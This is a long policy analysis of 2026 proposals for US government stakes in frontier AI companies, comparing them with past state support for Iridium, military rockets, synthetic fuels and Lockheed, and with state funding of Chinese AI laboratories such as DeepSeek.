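OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026, five months after the White House refused to guarantee AI companies' debts. On 2 June Sanders announced a bill to put half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund. Three days later Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman had been privately promoting the idea to officials well before Sanders announced his bill.

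Trump and OpenAI had in mind a voluntary donation of shares, which industry estimates cited by Fortune (2026) put at 1 to 5 percent of each company. Officials discussed putting the shares into "Trump Accounts", which are investment accounts for children, or into a state-owned sovereign wealth fund (eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*). At the start of July, the Financial Times reported that Altman wanted the leading AI companies to give 5 percent each (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Tom's Hardware noted that no other company had indicated it would take part. A Reuters source quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) said that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake.

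Sanders's bill would be compulsory and far larger. A seven-member commission would oversee the fund, and the government would get votes and board seats along with its shares. His office valued the fund at $7 trillion and promised every American $1,000 a year. Those payments would total roughly $340 billion a year, or about 5 percent of the fund's value. Many AI companies pay no dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to make the payments.

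Supporters of all these plans mainly argue that the public should share in the wealth AI creates. Trump said that a stake "would make 'em rich", referring to the American public (Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*). The economic argument is that if AI replaces a lot of human work, more income will go to whoever owns the machines, so people who live on wages need to own some of them too. Mallaby doubted that 5 percent would be enough. He calculated that 5 percent of the 12 biggest American AI companies, shared among everyone under 18, would come to a little under $20,000 each, which would not make up for a ruined career.

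National security came up mostly in arguments against the stakes. David Sacks, who had left the White House by then, wrote that nationalising AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion", and that beating China would be no victory if America ended up with a Chinese-style social credit system. Supporters had little reason to present the stakes as a rescue, because the companies could still raise money easily.

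Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also called for a public "stake", but he seems to have meant a say in how AI develops. In a clip that the journalist Rupar (2026) posted on 13 September, Amodei calls it "very strange" that a private company is building the technology. He says the government and the public need a stake, then adds, "And that's why we've supported regulation." In *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*, Bolt (2026) interprets this as suggesting joint governance rather than sole government control.

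In October, Anthropic committed 5 percent of its stock, subject to shareholders' approval, to a fund that the company, not the government, wholly owns (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to charities or directly pay groups of people, such as workers who lose out because of AI.

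### Where matters stood in early December

In his latest detailed remarks, an interview with TIME on 28 September, Trump ruled out nationalising the AI laboratories. Asked why the government didn't take shares in them as it had in Intel, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He said the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion.

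The federal government appears to have taken no stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI by early December 2026. Sanders's bill had not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, though he can reintroduce it in a Congress that his allies control.

Anthropic turned to private investors and began marketing its shares in the second week of November, at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. The shares were trading publicly by 30 November and rose sharply that day (Nitzberg, 2026, *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*). At least one leading laboratory could therefore still sell shares during the worst month of the sell-off in technology stocks, which weakens any argument that the government needed to buy such shares.

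### Donated shares and purchased shares

A government stake finances a company only if the company receives money for the shares. Suppose an AI laboratory has 100 million shares worth $1,000 each, for a total of $100 billion, and the government wants to own 5 percent.

| How the government gets 5 percent | Government pays | Company receives | Effect on existing shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders donate 5 million of their shares | Nothing | Nothing | They lose $5 billion |
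| The company issues 5.26 million new shares and gives them away | Nothing | Nothing | They lose $5 billion, as each share falls to $950 |
| The government buys 5 million shares from existing shareholders | $5 billion | Nothing | They swap shares for cash |
| The government buys 5.26 million new shares | $5.26 billion | $5.26 billion | They own a smaller part of a richer company |

Only the option in the last row provides money for chips or a training run. That row assumes the government pays the market price. If the government pays more, it also subsidizes existing shareholders, and the market price may be hard to determine during a crash.

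Some critics described the 2026 plans as a disguised bailout. Lichtenberg called a stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer", and Quartz reported similar criticism. That description is wrong for a donated stake, because the laboratory would have exactly as much cash as before.

A donation could still make it easier to raise private money. Mallaby suspects that Altman offered 5 percent to show investors that the government was on OpenAI's side and would steer contracts its way. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. In the example, the original shareholders keep 95 percent of the company, so they gain if the government's goodwill raises the company's value by more than about 5.3 percent. Intel's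 shares rose by far more than that, though other factors also favored Intel. Patterson, who thought OpenAI had ample access to capital, wondered whether it wanted government contracts or closer ties with the administration before going public.

### What the law and the budget allow

The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) describes several kinds of government stake. The government can lend to a company or buy its shares, as it did with Intel. It can take a share of a company's revenue, as it reportedly does from some Nvidia and AMD chip sales in exchange for permission to export the chips. It can also hold a golden share, which gives it special powers such as a veto over major decisions. The government obtained one in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. Only loans and purchases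 of new shares would give an AI company cash, and a revenue share would take cash away.

Buying shares also uses up appropriations much faster than lending, because an agency generally has to fund the full price of shares but only the expected loss on a loan. At Anthropic's target valuation, a 5 percent stake in new shares would cost about $74 billion, more than 40 times what Congress gave the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital for loans in 2025 and 2026. The administration could not easily repeat the Intel deal either, because Congress set aside the CHIPS money for semiconductors, and AI laboratories have no comparable unpaid grants.

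The government's legal authority to take stakes in companies is also in dispute. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit over the Intel stake argue that only Congress can authorise the president or an agency to become part-owner of a publicly traded company. A House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would create rules for such investments and, according to Patterson, retroactively approve existing ones. Hillman thinks a sovereign wealth fund would also need an act of Congress, so without one there might be no fund to hold even donated shares.

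The Congressional Research Service says that companies or their shareholders might challenge Sanders's bill as unconstitutional. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property. Sanders presents the transfer as a tax, which needs no compensation, but shareholders could argue that taking half a company counts as taking private property. The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and a court might decide that a tax on owning shares is a direct tax.

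Keith Porcaro considers outright seizure with compensation in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (2026). In his simplest example, the government takes all 100 million shares of a company at their market price of $2 and controls it for $200 million. Shareholders could sue for more. He thinks the government might take Anthropic for much less than its $1.4 trillion target valuation. At that valuation, even half of Anthropic would cost $700 billion, nearly as much as four hyperscalers together expected to spend in 2026. The money would go to the shareholders, so the government would still have to find more to train the next model.

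### Whether a stake makes a rescue more likely

A government that owns part of a company loses money if the company fails, which gives it a financial reason to step in. Whether this reason is strong enough depends on how much of the company it owns.

Suppose a laboratory will be worth $100 billion if it gets $20 billion that taxpayers will never recover, and nothing if it doesn't. A government that owned 5 percent of the laboratory would spend $20 billion to save shares worth $5 billion. If it owned 50 percent, the shares would be worth $50 billion, more than the rescue cost. On financial grounds alone, a rescue is justified only if the value saved is more than 20 times the cost for a 5 percent stake, or more than twice the cost for a 50 percent stake. Sanders's plan would therefore create a much stronger incentive to rescue companies than OpenAI's offer, even though he intends it to take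 wealth from them.

Two further points weaken the argument for a small stake. Shareholders are paid last when a company fails, so much of any rescue money would benefit lenders before it helped the government's shares. The Treasury also already has a claim on the future profits of every American company through the 21 percent federal corporate income tax, yet it does not save most companies that fail.

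The political incentive could be larger than the financial one. If the government put AI shares into millions of children's accounts, their parents would see any losses. If families came to expect $1,000 a year from Sanders's fund, few politicians would want to end the payments. Some of this pressure already exists. According to the Congressional Research Service, eight technology companies with large AI businesses make up more than 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500, so many people's pensions depend on them.

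A stake can also change how a company and its lenders behave before any crisis. The economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" to describe how state-owned factories in socialist Hungary overspent because their managers expected the state to cover the losses. The state owned those factories entirely, so they are only loosely comparable to a company in which it holds 5 percent. But if investors interpret a donation as Mallaby does, it could create some of the same moral hazard as a loan guarantee.

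Intel provides some evidence that a government will help a company it partly owns, since Lutnick looked for customers for it. But he might have done so anyway, because before taking the stake the administration had already decided that Intel mattered for security. The largest American stakes of recent decades, in General Motors and the insurer AIG, also don't show whether ownership leads a government to help a company, because the government acquired them by rescuing those companies.

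### What an owner can demand

A government can also use ownership to restrain a company. With votes and board seats, it could object when a laboratory signed computing contracts it had little prospect of paying for, or make the laboratory raise more money from shareholders before borrowing again. If the government later bought new shares at a low price, existing shareholders would own a much smaller part of the company and so pay for some of their own mistakes, which they would not do under a loan guarantee. Hillman adds that taxpayers who support a company without getting shares risk losses but get none of the gain.

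How much the government can restrain a company it partly owns depends on the rights attached to its stake. Sanders's bill would give the government real power over a company, along with the strongest financial reason to rescue it. The Intel stake came without a board seat, and nobody has published terms for the donations that Trump and Altman discussed. A passive 5 percent holding would give the government almost no power to stop a laboratory from overborrowing.

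A government with power as an owner must also be willing to use it when doing so would lose money. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) pointed out that stakes would give the government a financial incentive to help AI companies grow. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models over concerns about their safeguards, and later lifted them. If the government had owned 5 percent of the company at its later target valuation, a restriction that cut the share price by a tenth would have cost the government $7 billion on paper. That is small next to the federal budget, but with a 50 percent stake the loss would have been $70 billion, and officials might have hesitated to impose the controls. A golden share would avoid this conflict by letting the government veto reckless borrowing without holding a stake that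 could lose value as a result, but it would not bring the laboratory any money.

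## What governments did when private money left other strategic industries

Private investors have not yet abandoned a leading American AI laboratory, so nobody knows whether the government would replace their money. But it has faced that choice in other industries. Satellite phones, space launch and synthetic fuel each lost private backing after the government had come to want them for national security. The government rescued satellite phones cheaply, spent heavily on rockets and abandoned synthetic fuel.

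### Iridium's satellites

Iridium sold satellite phone calls from anywhere on Earth. The electronics company Motorola planned the system in the 1980s and built its 66 satellites, and the project cost about $5 billion. Service began in November 1998. By then, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Iridium*, business travellers could use ordinary mobile phones in most of the cities they visited, and few wanted a $3,000 handset the size of a brick. Iridium went bankrupt in August 1999.

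Motorola was Iridium's supplier and guaranteed some of its debts, like Nvidia in OpenAI's Ohio lease. Iridium paid Motorola about $3.7 billion over four years. Bankruptcy judge James Peck thought investors may have counted on Motorola to keep Iridium from failing, although it had no duty to do so (*In re Iridium Operating, LLC*, 2007).

The Pentagon was already an Iridium customer. It had its own secure ground station in Hawaii, and in April 1999 it had awarded Motorola a $219 million contract for handsets, pagers and airtime. But it did not save the original company. When commercial service ended in March 2000, the Pentagon lost most of its investment, according to Nextgov's *DOD out millions with Iridium* (2000). Craig McCaw, who had made a fortune in mobile phones, nearly invested $600 million that spring but withdrew as technology shares fell. Motorola then prepared to steer the satellites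 into the atmosphere to burn up.

Dan Colussy, a retired airline executive, found four investors willing to pay $25 million for the Iridium satellite system, or half a cent for each dollar it had cost. They needed two kinds of government help. In December 2000 the Pentagon agreed to pay $72 million for two years of unlimited airtime for up to 20,000 government users, with options that could bring the total to $252 million by 2007. Good Morning America's *Pentagon Moves to Keep Iridium Satellites Aloft* (2000) reported that the new owners called this contract a precondition of the sale.

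The government also promised to cover Motorola if a satellite fell on someone. Colussy had found $3 billion of insurance, but Motorola wanted more. Under the agreement, which Law Insider published as *Indemnification Contract*, the government would pay claims that insurance did not cover. In return, it could order the satellites down if the new company went bankrupt or changed hands.

In a press release reprinted in Spaceflight Now's *U.S. military buys airtime on Iridium satellite system* (2000), the Pentagon said it was buying the airtime because the Navy needed more than twice the capacity it had, and because special forces, rescue teams and polar units would benefit from secure calls on a small handset. No other low-orbit system covered the whole globe, according to the Clinton Presidential Library. Officials also worried that falling satellites would frighten the public, so military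 need may not have been the only motive.

The rescue was cheap because earlier investors had already lost the money spent building the network. Bankruptcy freed the company from interest on about $5 billion of debt. Boeing agreed to run the satellites for $3.5 million a month, compared with the $45 million Motorola had charged, so the Pentagon's $3 million a month nearly covered the fee. The new company needed 60,000 customers to break even, while the old one had needed a million.

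Iridium's shares traded at $48.75 the day after service began but became worthless. The banks took the $25 million because they had no better offer. Other creditors sued Motorola for more than $4 billion. Judge Peck ruled that they had not proved Iridium was insolvent when it paid Motorola, and the case ended without Motorola paying anything out of pocket, according to Via Satellite's *Motorola Settles Iridium Bankruptcy Cases* (2008). The satellite service continued. In 2019 the Pentagon signed a seven-year airtime contract worth $738.5 million, and in June 2026 the launch company Rocket Lab agreed to buy Iridium for $8 billion, as *'The start of a new era'* (2026) reported.

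Iridium's rival Globalstar went bankrupt in February 2002. The Pentagon could already use Iridium, which had better coverage, and it apparently gave Globalstar no comparable support. An investment firm bought Globalstar for $43 million anyway. The Pentagon may have cared more about having one satellite phone network than about the industry as a whole.

### Rockets without commercial customers

The Pentagon spent far more to keep two families of rockets in production. In 1995 it started a programme to develop cheaper rockets for military and intelligence satellites, and planned to pick a single company. But forecasters expected a boom in commercial satellites, partly because of networks like Iridium, and in November 1997 the Pentagon decided the market could support both Boeing's Delta IV and Lockheed Martin's Atlas V. According to the GAO, Congress's auditor, it planned to give each company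 at most $500 million for development. It expected the companies to pay the rest. The Department of Defense's *EELV Program Assessment* (2010) records that the Pentagon's planners assumed the new rockets would win about 60 percent of the world market.

The expected boom in commercial launches did not come. At one point the two rockets had fewer than 12 booked between them, and Furniss, a reporter for Flightglobal, wrote that the Air Force might have to subsidise the companies by hundreds of millions of dollars.

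Factories and launch pads cost a lot to keep open even in a year with few launches. The companies had expected to spread that cost over many commercial customers, but the Pentagon took it on instead, as Chaplain (2014) described to a Senate committee in *Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle*. In 2004 a presidential policy required the Pentagon to pay the programme's fixed costs in full, and from 2005 it negotiated two contracts with each company. One paid for the rockets and the labour of building them. The other, for "launch capability", covered costs such as launch-pad and factory overheads, engineering support and administrative salaries.

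The capability contracts cost $1 billion for the ten months from October 2007, according to SpaceNews. A later one-year contract cost nearly $1 billion, and would-be competitors called it a subsidy. In its 2004 report *Defense Space Activities*, GAO had expected the government to bear a large share of the costs until a commercial market emerged, and the government did so for well over a decade.

The Pentagon wanted two rockets so that it could still launch satellites if a failure grounded one of them. It could not buy cheaper launches abroad because American policy required government satellites to fly on American-made rockets. In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin merged their government launch businesses into United Launch Alliance (ULA), so the government paid a single seller for both rockets. The Federal Trade Commission at first opposed the merger because it would reduce competition, but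 the Pentagon argued that the security benefits of having two rocket families outweighed that loss.

ULA's launches were very reliable, but costs rose. Pentagon officials told Chaplain's team that until 2010 the programme had concentrated on successful missions rather than cost. They later collected detailed figures for things like engine prices, which helped them negotiate a better contract in 2013. The Air Force's budget for an average of six launches a year grew by 60 percent from 2011 to 2014, according to *Senate Hearing 113-762*. Kornai's soft budget constraint seems to apply, since the government reimbursed ULA's fixed costs and had no other supplier. The government did recover some money when ULA sold launches to other customers, because ULA had to compensate the Pentagon for using facilities that the Pentagon was paying for.

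The rocket programme is the clearest of these cases because the government took over a cost it had expected private customers to pay. Boeing and Lockheed Martin never made the commercial profits they had hoped for, but they kept their businesses. The government's dependence on them began to ease only in 2015, when SpaceX, which had grown with the help of NASA contracts, won approval to compete for these military launches.

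### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

After the Iranian revolution of 1979 pushed up oil prices, President Jimmy Carter proposed an $88 billion corporation (roughly $350 billion in today's money) to reduce American dependence on foreign oil, according to Time's *The Synthetic Fuels Corporation is mired in mismanagement*. Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in June 1980 to support fuels made from coal, shale and tar sands, with slightly less than $20 billion available immediately. The national target was to produce the equivalent of 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992.

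The corporation relied on private companies to build the plants and offered them loan guarantees and price guarantees. Under a price guarantee, the government pays the difference if the market price falls below an agreed level. As a last resort, the corporation could build its own plants, according to Resources for the Future's *Whither Synfuels*.

When oil prices began to fall in mid-1982, companies lowered their price forecasts and withdrew, leaving the corporation with billions of dollars and hardly any projects to support. Resources for the Future's *Synfuels* reported that only two large plants were under construction at the start of 1983. Both had received government help before the corporation existed, and together they would produce the equivalent of 32,000 barrels of oil a day, about 6 percent of the 1987 target. The corporation had the power to build plants itself but did not use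 it to replace the companies that had left.

Congress cut the U.S. Synthetic Fuels Corporation's spending authority by nearly half in 1984. In December 1985 President Ronald Reagan signed a bill to close the corporation, and its power to make new awards ended the following April. The fall in oil prices had made synthetic fuel a bad investment and eased the fear of shortages, so the security case weakened just as the private money left. Politics also mattered, because the Reagan administration had never intended to give the corporation more money, according to the Congressional Research Service (1983).

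The government replaced private owners at one plant, Great Plains in North Dakota, which turned coal into gas. The Energy Department had guaranteed a $1.5 billion loan for it. The plant worked, but its gas cost too much to compete. In 1985 the department refused to ease the terms of the loan, the owners gave up the plant, and the department took it over and kept it running. Three years later the department sold the plant to an electricity cooperative for a small fraction of its original cost. The department paid because it had guaranteed the loan before prices fell, not because it had made a new judgement that the country needed the gas.

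In *The Death of Synfuels*, published by Resources for the Future, Hans Landsberg pointed out that the price guarantees exposed taxpayers to much less risk than the loan guarantee, because the government owed nothing unless a plant produced fuel. The price guarantees would have become expensive if the programme had succeeded. At a guaranteed price $30 above the market, 500,000 barrels a day would have cost the government about $5.5 billion a year.

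Landsberg nonetheless thought that closing the corporation could prove unwise, because oil would eventually become expensive again. He wanted the government to fund research into the technology instead of setting production targets. Oil stayed cheap for most of the next 15 years, which made the closure look better than he expected, although research would have cost far less than the plants.

### Lockheed and the telecom companies

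The aircraft maker Lockheed, one of the Pentagon's largest contractors, nearly ran out of money in 1971. It had lost heavily on military contracts, and the bankruptcy of Rolls-Royce, which made the engines for its new TriStar airliner, threatened the rest of the business. Congress, by a single vote in the Senate, authorised guarantees of up to $250 million for bank loans to troubled companies, and only Lockheed applied.

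*Implementation of the Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* (Staats, 1978) reports that Lockheed's guaranteed borrowing peaked at $245 million in September 1974. In October 1977, its 24 banks replaced the guaranteed loans with an ordinary $100 million credit line. The Treasury gained about $30.5 million, mainly from fees. This does not prove that the guarantee was a good bet, because the fees may have been too low for the risk of losing up to $250 million.

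Lockheed's shareholders kept their company, whereas Iridium's lost everything. The military did need Lockheed, but the immediate problem was a civilian airliner, and Lockheed's military work could perhaps have continued in bankruptcy. Congress probably also cared about jobs and the banks' losses.

The telecom companies that failed after 2000 got no federal rescue, although they carried much of the country's data. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 and WorldCom in July. WorldCom had $107 billion of assets, and its bankruptcy was then the largest in American history. Courts reduced the companies' debts while their networks kept running, and other carriers had plenty of spare fibre. WorldCom's huge accounting fraud also made it hard to defend.

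The government protected its security interests in Global Crossing by controlling who could buy the company, and the Treasury did not have to lend anything. A Hong Kong company that wanted a large stake withdrew in 2003 during a national-security review, and the government set security conditions for the Singaporean company that took control.

### What the money saved

| Case | Federal support | What survived | Original shareholders or owners |
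|---|---|---|---|
| Iridium, 2000 | $72 million for two years, plus cover for accidents | The satellites and the phone service | Lost everything |
| Delta IV and Atlas V, from 2005 | About $1 billion a year for fixed costs | Both rocket families and the companies behind them | Kept their businesses |
| Great Plains, 1985 | $1.5 billion loan guarantee | The plant | Gave up the plant |
| Most other synthetic fuel projects | Guarantees on offer | Almost nothing | Cut their losses |
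| Lockheed, 1971 | Guarantees of up to $250 million | The company | Kept their shares |
| Global Crossing and WorldCom, 2002 | None | The networks | Lost nearly everything |

The Pentagon paid for Iridium and the rockets because it could say exactly what it needed them for, had no good alternative, and could afford them. Synthetic fuel met none of these conditions. The armed forces could run on ordinary oil, which was plentiful again, and meeting the production targets would have cost tens of billions of dollars. The telecom networks had obvious military uses, but other companies could supply the same thing, and bankruptcy kept the cables working at no cost to the government.

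Lockheed fits the pattern less well, and there are too few cases to show what mattered most. Two of them could easily have ended differently. One more vote against Lockheed would have stopped its loan guarantee, and Motorola could have brought down Iridium's satellites before Colussy found his investors.

### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI costs much more than these programmes did. OpenAI's contract with Oracle averages $60 billion a year, about 60 times what the Pentagon paid annually to keep two rocket families available and more than 1,600 times what the Pentagon paid Iridium each year. Adjusting for inflation narrows the gap only slightly. Only the Synthetic Fuels Corporation was planned on a comparable scale, and Congress closed it before it had spent most of its money.

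The government would spend far less if it only wanted to use existing AI. It could keep a bankrupt laboratory's latest model running for soldiers and intelligence analysts on a small part of the laboratory's chips, much as it kept Iridium's satellites in orbit without paying to build them. That might satisfy the Pentagon, but it would not fund frontier development. Iridium's satellites stayed useful for well over a decade, while an AI model can fall behind its rivals within months. To stay at the frontier, the government would have to keep paying for new training runs, which makes the rocket programme, with its continuing bills, a better comparison than Iridium.

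AI also has more suppliers, at least five by David Sacks's count in 2025. If one laboratory failed, the Pentagon could buy from another, as it could with telecom networks. The rocket programme suggests this might change if only one or two were left. The Pentagon paid for a second rocket as insurance against a grounding, and AI models can be taken out of service too, as two leading American ones were in June 2026. A ban on Chinese models in military work would make the remaining American suppliers harder to replace, as the American-rocket policy did for ULA.

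Like synthetic fuel, AI relies on private partners. The Pentagon's lending office has sometimes required matching private investment, so if investors left AI altogether, the office could end up like the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, with money to spend and few projects that qualified.

Cheap oil solved the problem that had led Congress to support synthetic fuel, but cheaper AI would not ease security fears in the same way. If competition from cheap Chinese models bankrupted American laboratories, officials would probably worry more about China, and the case for public money would grow stronger. The comparison with oil works better if AI models stop improving, because the security case would then weaken too.

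Timing would also affect who benefited. Iridium's satellites stayed in orbit during the sixteen months between its bankruptcy and its rescue, but a laboratory could lose its best researchers in much less time. To keep the team together, a government would have to step in early, while shareholders still had something to save, so its help might resemble Lockheed's guarantee. If it cared only about the data centres, it could wait for the bankruptcy courts, as happened with the telecom networks.

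## State capital for AI in China, the Gulf and Europe

China is a partial test of whether a state can replace private money for AI. Private and foreign investors have withdrawn from many of its technology start-ups since 2021, and governments and state companies now provide most of the remaining money. The Gulf states also invest heavily in AI, mainly through American companies, and the European Union wants to subsidise very large computing centres.

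### The fall in private investment in China

Venture capital funds gather money from outside investors and use it to buy shares in young companies. Private equity funds do the same with more mature companies that are not on the stock market. Foreigners' share of the money raised by both kinds of fund in China fell from 91 percent in 2006 to 2 percent in 2025, according to Kwan's *China’s VC/PE Market Transformed by the Rise of State-owned Capital*. Kwan attributes the fall mainly to China's new rules on data and monopolies, which made its big internet companies less attractive, and to worsening relations with Washington, which led American pension funds and universities to stop or reduce their investments.

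Dollar-denominated funds raised only about $4 billion in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *China Private Equity Enters Consolidation Phase as Fundraising Crunch Persists* (2026). In 2022, dollar venture funds alone raised $17.3 billion, according to Preqin data cited in StartupTalky's *Investment in China's Startup Scene Has Dried Up*.

Investment from domestic yuan funds also fell, according to Axios' *China's venture capital collapse* (2024). The table shows how much state and private institutions promised to Chinese venture and private equity funds each year. The figures come from 财联社's *中国私募股权市场出资人解读报告2025* (2025) ("Report on investors in China's private equity market 2025").

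| Year | Commitments, trillion yuan | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.07 | |
| 2021 | 2.01 | -3 percent |
| 2022 | 1.57 | -22 percent |
| 2023 | 1.54 | -2 percent |
| 2024 | 1.28 | -17 percent |

State-affiliated investors' share of committed capital rose from just under 79 percent in 2021 to more than 90 percent in 2025, according to data from Zerone cited in Chen (2026), *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*. A banker quoted in KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy* gave a lower estimate, putting the state's contribution to yuan funds at 41 percent in 2023, up from 20 percent in 2014. Many investors are partly state-owned, so the estimates depend heavily on how each count classifies them. Stanford SCCEI's *Do China’s Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?* reports research that traced ownership through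 business registrations and found that the state invested about six times as much as private investors did, which is closer to Zerone's figure.

The state's larger share of a smaller total does not mean that it made up for the lost private money. In 2021 the state committed about 1.58 trillion yuan, or 79 percent of all commitments. In 2024 all investors together committed only 1.28 trillion, so the state must have committed less than in 2021, provided the two counts cover the same market. The state was already the main source of money in 2021, and its share rose because it cut back more slowly than private investors did.

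The value of early-stage AI deals in China also fell, from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025, according to PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (2026). Unusually high prices in 2021 account for some of the drop, but state funds did not keep early-stage funding at its old level.

### How state investors behave

Governments often invest through guidance funds, which put public money into other funds alongside private investors to steer investment towards chosen industries. To attract those investors, the state often agrees to be repaid last. For example, a government and private investors might each put 50 million yuan into a fund, with the private investors having first claim to their money plus a 10 percent return. If the fund ends up with 80 million, the private investors get 55 million and the government gets 25 million. This protects private investors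 much as Broadcom's promise protected Anthropic's lenders.

China's government guidance funds work only if private investors also invest. *Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* counts more than 1,800 such funds by 2021, with a combined target of about $1.52 trillion. Only 26 percent had reached their target size, partly because the funds could not find enough good private partners.

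State investors are also cautious. Kwan explains that they must preserve and increase the value of state assets, so their managers prefer older, safer companies because they could be blamed for a loss. Several agencies may have to approve a deal after a fund's own committee agrees to it. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping was still urging financial firms to invest early and in small companies.

Many investment contracts contain buy-back clauses, which oblige a company or its founder to return the investor's money if, for example, the company has not gone public by a certain date. As going public became harder, state funds increasingly enforced these clauses. Fortune (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that they were trying to recover money even from insolvent start-ups. Enforcing the clauses withdraws state capital when companies are least able to replace it, instead of making up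 for a lack of private capital.

Local governments also generally require a fund to invest more in local companies than the government put in. *Venture Capital in China Flounders as State Takes Over (Part 1)* (Caixin Global, 2024) quotes a complaint from Jin Yuhang, who runs a venture firm in Sichuan where state capital made up 90 percent of investors: "Recently I feel like I've turned into the Minister of Investment Promotion." According to Part 2 of the article (2025), such complaints led the central government to tell local governments in January 2025 not to set up funds merely to lure companies to their area. Kwan still described local investment requirements as general practice in 2026.

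Research on AI companies is more favourable to the state. In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) found that government funds backed companies that looked weaker beforehand but then grew faster than the ones private funds chose. The government-backed companies also tended to start with less software, and it is easier to grow fast from a low base. Private funds often followed the government's lead. Of the AI companies funded by both, 71 percent received government money first, according to Stanford SCCEI's summary of the study, *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*.

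These results suggest that state money can attract private money when private investors are available. They are much weaker evidence about what happens after those investors leave. ECGI's *The Hidden Tradeoff in Public Venture Capital* describes a possible drawback of state funds, which may crowd out entrepreneurs in industries the government does not favour.

The clearest Chinese rescues came from the city of Hefei, whose investment company bought shares in the struggling screen maker BOE and electric car maker NIO on condition that they moved production or headquarters there. Hefei became a centre of both industries. The city acted to build up its own economy rather than for national security, and the sums were small by the standards of frontier AI. NIO's rescue in 2020 took 7 billion yuan, or about $1 billion.

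### Three national funds

| Fund | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Third phase of the national chip fund, 2024 | 344 billion yuan | Chip factories, equipment and materials |
| National AI industry fund, 2025 | 60 billion yuan, nearly all from the third chip fund | Shares in AI companies |
| National venture guidance fund, 2025 | 100 billion yuan from the central government, which hopes to attract about 1 trillion in all | Mostly very young technology companies |

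Adding up the table would count the AI fund's money twice. The chip fund matters most of the three for national security, because China wants to stop depending on foreign chips. By Kwan's figures, the fund's three phases since 2014 total about 700 billion yuan, or roughly $105 billion. Four American hyperscalers expected to spend that much in less than two months of 2026.

The AI fund has been slow to invest. An official said in October 2026 that it had backed a batch of good projects, but 财新网's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) ("Ministry: 60-billion-yuan national AI fund has backed a batch of projects") listed only three disclosed direct investments. *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) ("AI investments of three national funds"), a tally on 新浪网 based on company registrations and news reports, found about 16, worth some 5.4 billion yuan in total. That was less than a tenth of the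 fund after 21 months. The tally omits stakes of undisclosed size, so the real total may be higher. If the tally is roughly right, the government still has more than 50 billion yuan that it could use if funding tightened.

The venture guidance fund would be little help to a frontier laboratory. It passes money through three regional funds to many smaller funds, and most of the money has to go to companies at their earliest stages.

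### How the leading Chinese laboratories raised money

DeepSeek took no outside investment until 2026. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that its founder Liang Wenfeng also started, paid for everything, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). DeepSeek then raised money twice in about four months. Most details of the second round come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, whose figures 凤凰网 reported in Chinese.

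| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | About 50 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| State investors' share | 2 percent | 27 percent |
| State investors' money | About 1 billion yuan | About 28.5 billion yuan |
| Largest investors | Liang, 20 billion; Tencent, 10 billion | Tencent and the battery maker CATL, 10 billion each |

The national AI fund was the only state investor known to have taken part in DeepSeek's first funding round. It got better terms than any other outside investor, with voting rights and no five-year ban on selling its shares, according to 金融界. But it owned only about 0.28 percent of the company, as 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) ("DeepSeek's first funding round completed") reported, so its votes alone could not decide anything.

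Much larger state companies joined the second round, including the telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom, the broker Citic Securities and the insurer China Life. State money still looks like an addition to private capital. DeepSeek first sought 50 billion yuan and doubled its target amid "overwhelming demand", according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). Non-state investors provided about 77 billion yuan, so DeepSeek would have passed its original target without any state money.

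DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target to build up a reserve in case an AI bubble burst, and because of the price of chips. While it was raising the money, the price in China of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries. At that price, the whole second round would buy about 44,000 chips, fewer than half the number planned for Solstice, the American government's largest AI supercomputer.

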